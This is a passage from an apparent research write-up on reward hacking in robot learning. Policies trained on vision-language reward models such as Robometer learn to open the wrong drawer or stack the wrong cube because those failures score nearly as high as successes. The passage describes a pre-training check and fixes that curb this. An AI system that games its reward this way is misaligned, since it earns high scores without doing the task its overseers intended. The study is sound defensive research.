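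In the simplified example, wrong-object failures become more common as optimisation strengthens, peaking at 37% of episodes at $1/\beta\approx 9$. Successes, which receive slightly higher rewards, begin to replace them only beyond that point.

If wrong-object failures score highest, strong optimisation produces more of them and fewer successes. Luo and colleagues showed this with a policy that had already trained on both reward models, and whose wrong-object failures averaged 0.70 against 0.63 for its successes. They left the network unchanged and learned only which of 24 fixed noise patterns to feed it. In one run on Robometer's reward, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54, while the average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79. This is ordinary overoptimisation, with a reward model made for robots.

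The rule predicts the direction of a change better than its size. Using the actual scores of all 512 episodes, Luo and colleagues calculated that training with Robometer should raise success by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. Over eight runs, the real increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. For another reward, the calculated gain in success was more than twice the real one. Reweighting can only make existing behaviours more or less common, whereas real training also creates new ones and may stop well short of the best policy.

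### A check before training

Since the rule needs only the starting policy's episodes, Luo and colleagues turned it into a test to run before training. They run the starting policy, label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score all the episodes with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the episodes they compete with, training with that reward is likely to make those failures more common. The test takes 120 to 512 episodes. If no simulator can supply the labels, a person can assign them by watching the videos.

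The reward for a wrong-object failure should be compared with the rewards for the outcomes it can replace. In the drawer task, it can replace any other outcome, so the comparison is with the average reward over all episodes. In a second task, the robot must stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while another cube lies nearby. The starting policy chooses a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the wrong cube replaces stacking the right one, and the comparison is with the reward for successes.

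When both cubes were red or nearly red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, almost regardless of which cube it was. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted beforehand that training would favour the wrong cube only when it lay in that position. With the wrong cube there, wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% of episodes. When the cubes swapped places, wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero and success rose to 88%. An accuracy score for the reward model alone could not have shown that the same flaw would be harmful in one layout and harmless in the other.

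The check was right in all nine of the studies in which Luo and colleagues trained the full policy, and in seven of them they made the prediction beforehand. But the nine studies cover only two tasks, and eight of them use some form of Robometer's output. The check also requires someone to anticipate the failure. If nobody had made "opened the upper drawer" a separate category, those episodes would have been grouped with the other failures. Watching the highest-scoring failures before choosing the categories would reduce this risk, though it can't reveal an exploit that the starting policy never produces.

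### Putting the other drawers back

Gentler training doesn't fix a reward that the check flags. Wrong-object failures increased with distance from the starting policy at every checkpoint, so stopping early reduces successes as well as failures of this kind. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction. The difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes, as one would expect from a model that doesn't distinguish between the drawers. Baumli and colleagues' competing captions rely on a similar contrast, so they would probably fail with such a model too.

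The fix that worked was to have the simulator re-render the frames after each episode, with every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position, and score them with the same Robometer. If the robot opened only the upper drawer when the instruction named a different one, the new frames show a cabinet on which nothing has moved. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the score for successes hardly changed (0.64 to 0.61).

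Policies trained on this reward succeeded 14.1 points more often, while wrong-object failures rose only 1.9 points. Both changes were nearly the same as with the simulator's own reward. In the stacking layout that had gone wrong, wrong-object stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the new policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the earlier Robometer policies. Their success rates were about the same.

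Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything back didn't help, so the benefit comes from the reset. Training with a simpler rule, which cancels the reward if any other object moves by more than 1 mm, cut successes to 25 out of 512. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had moved another drawer that far, so the rule would have cancelled their rewards.

The repair needs a simulator and a list of the objects that the instruction names. It wouldn't suit a task like clearing a path, where the robot has to move things nobody mentioned. It also hides side effects by design, so a policy that did the task would lose no reward for knocking over every other object in the scene. This did no visible harm in the drawer task, since the robot opened the upper drawer about as often as it did when trained on the simulator's reward.

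An alternative is to train a reward on labelled examples of the task. Luo and colleagues fitted a simple logistic classifier to 384 labelled drawer episodes, using image features from the policy's own cameras. Used as a reward, the classifier raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Robometer, a reward model with 4 billion parameters, had raised success by 8.4 points from the same starting policy. Multiplying the two rewards together worked no better than using the classifier alone. However, the classifier is useless for any other task, and some of its training examples came from policies that had already learned to exploit a reward model.

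### Which gains in accuracy help

The value of a larger model depends mainly on which errors it removes. The simplified calculation, again with $1/\beta=2$, can compare two hypothetical improvements to Robometer. One lowers the score for ordinary failures to zero, and the other lowers the score for wrong-object failures to that of ordinary failures.

| Reward model | Success score | Wrong-object score | Other-failure score | Success after training | Wrong-object failures after training |
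|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 30% | 23% |
| Better on ordinary failures | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0 | 35% | 27% |
| Better on wrong-object failures | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 34% | 11% |

Both improvements raise success by about the same amount, but the model that improves on ordinary failures makes wrong-object failures more common than Robometer does. A benchmark would hardly distinguish the two models. The first would have an overall AUROC of 0.92 if it ranked every ordinary failure below every success, and the second would have 0.91 if it separated wrong-object failures from successes as well as Robometer separates ordinary failures from successes. Higher overall accuracy protects a policy from this exploit only if the model gives lower scores to failures that look like progress.

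Luo and colleagues' results don't show whether larger models make that kind of gain. RoboReward has twice as many parameters as Robometer and increased wrong-object failures at least as much, but the two models also differ in their training. Both are based on small Qwen3-VL models. The best general models of 2026 are far better at locating things in an image, so a frontier model may well be able to identify the middle drawer.

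Running every size of Qwen3-VL on the starting policy's 512 drawer episodes would show whether the score for the wrong drawer falls as the model grows, or whether only the easy failures score lower. The episodes already have labels, and the test requires no policy training. At 3.5 cents per video, roughly what Gemini 3.1 Pro costs, scoring all of them would cost about $18 per model.
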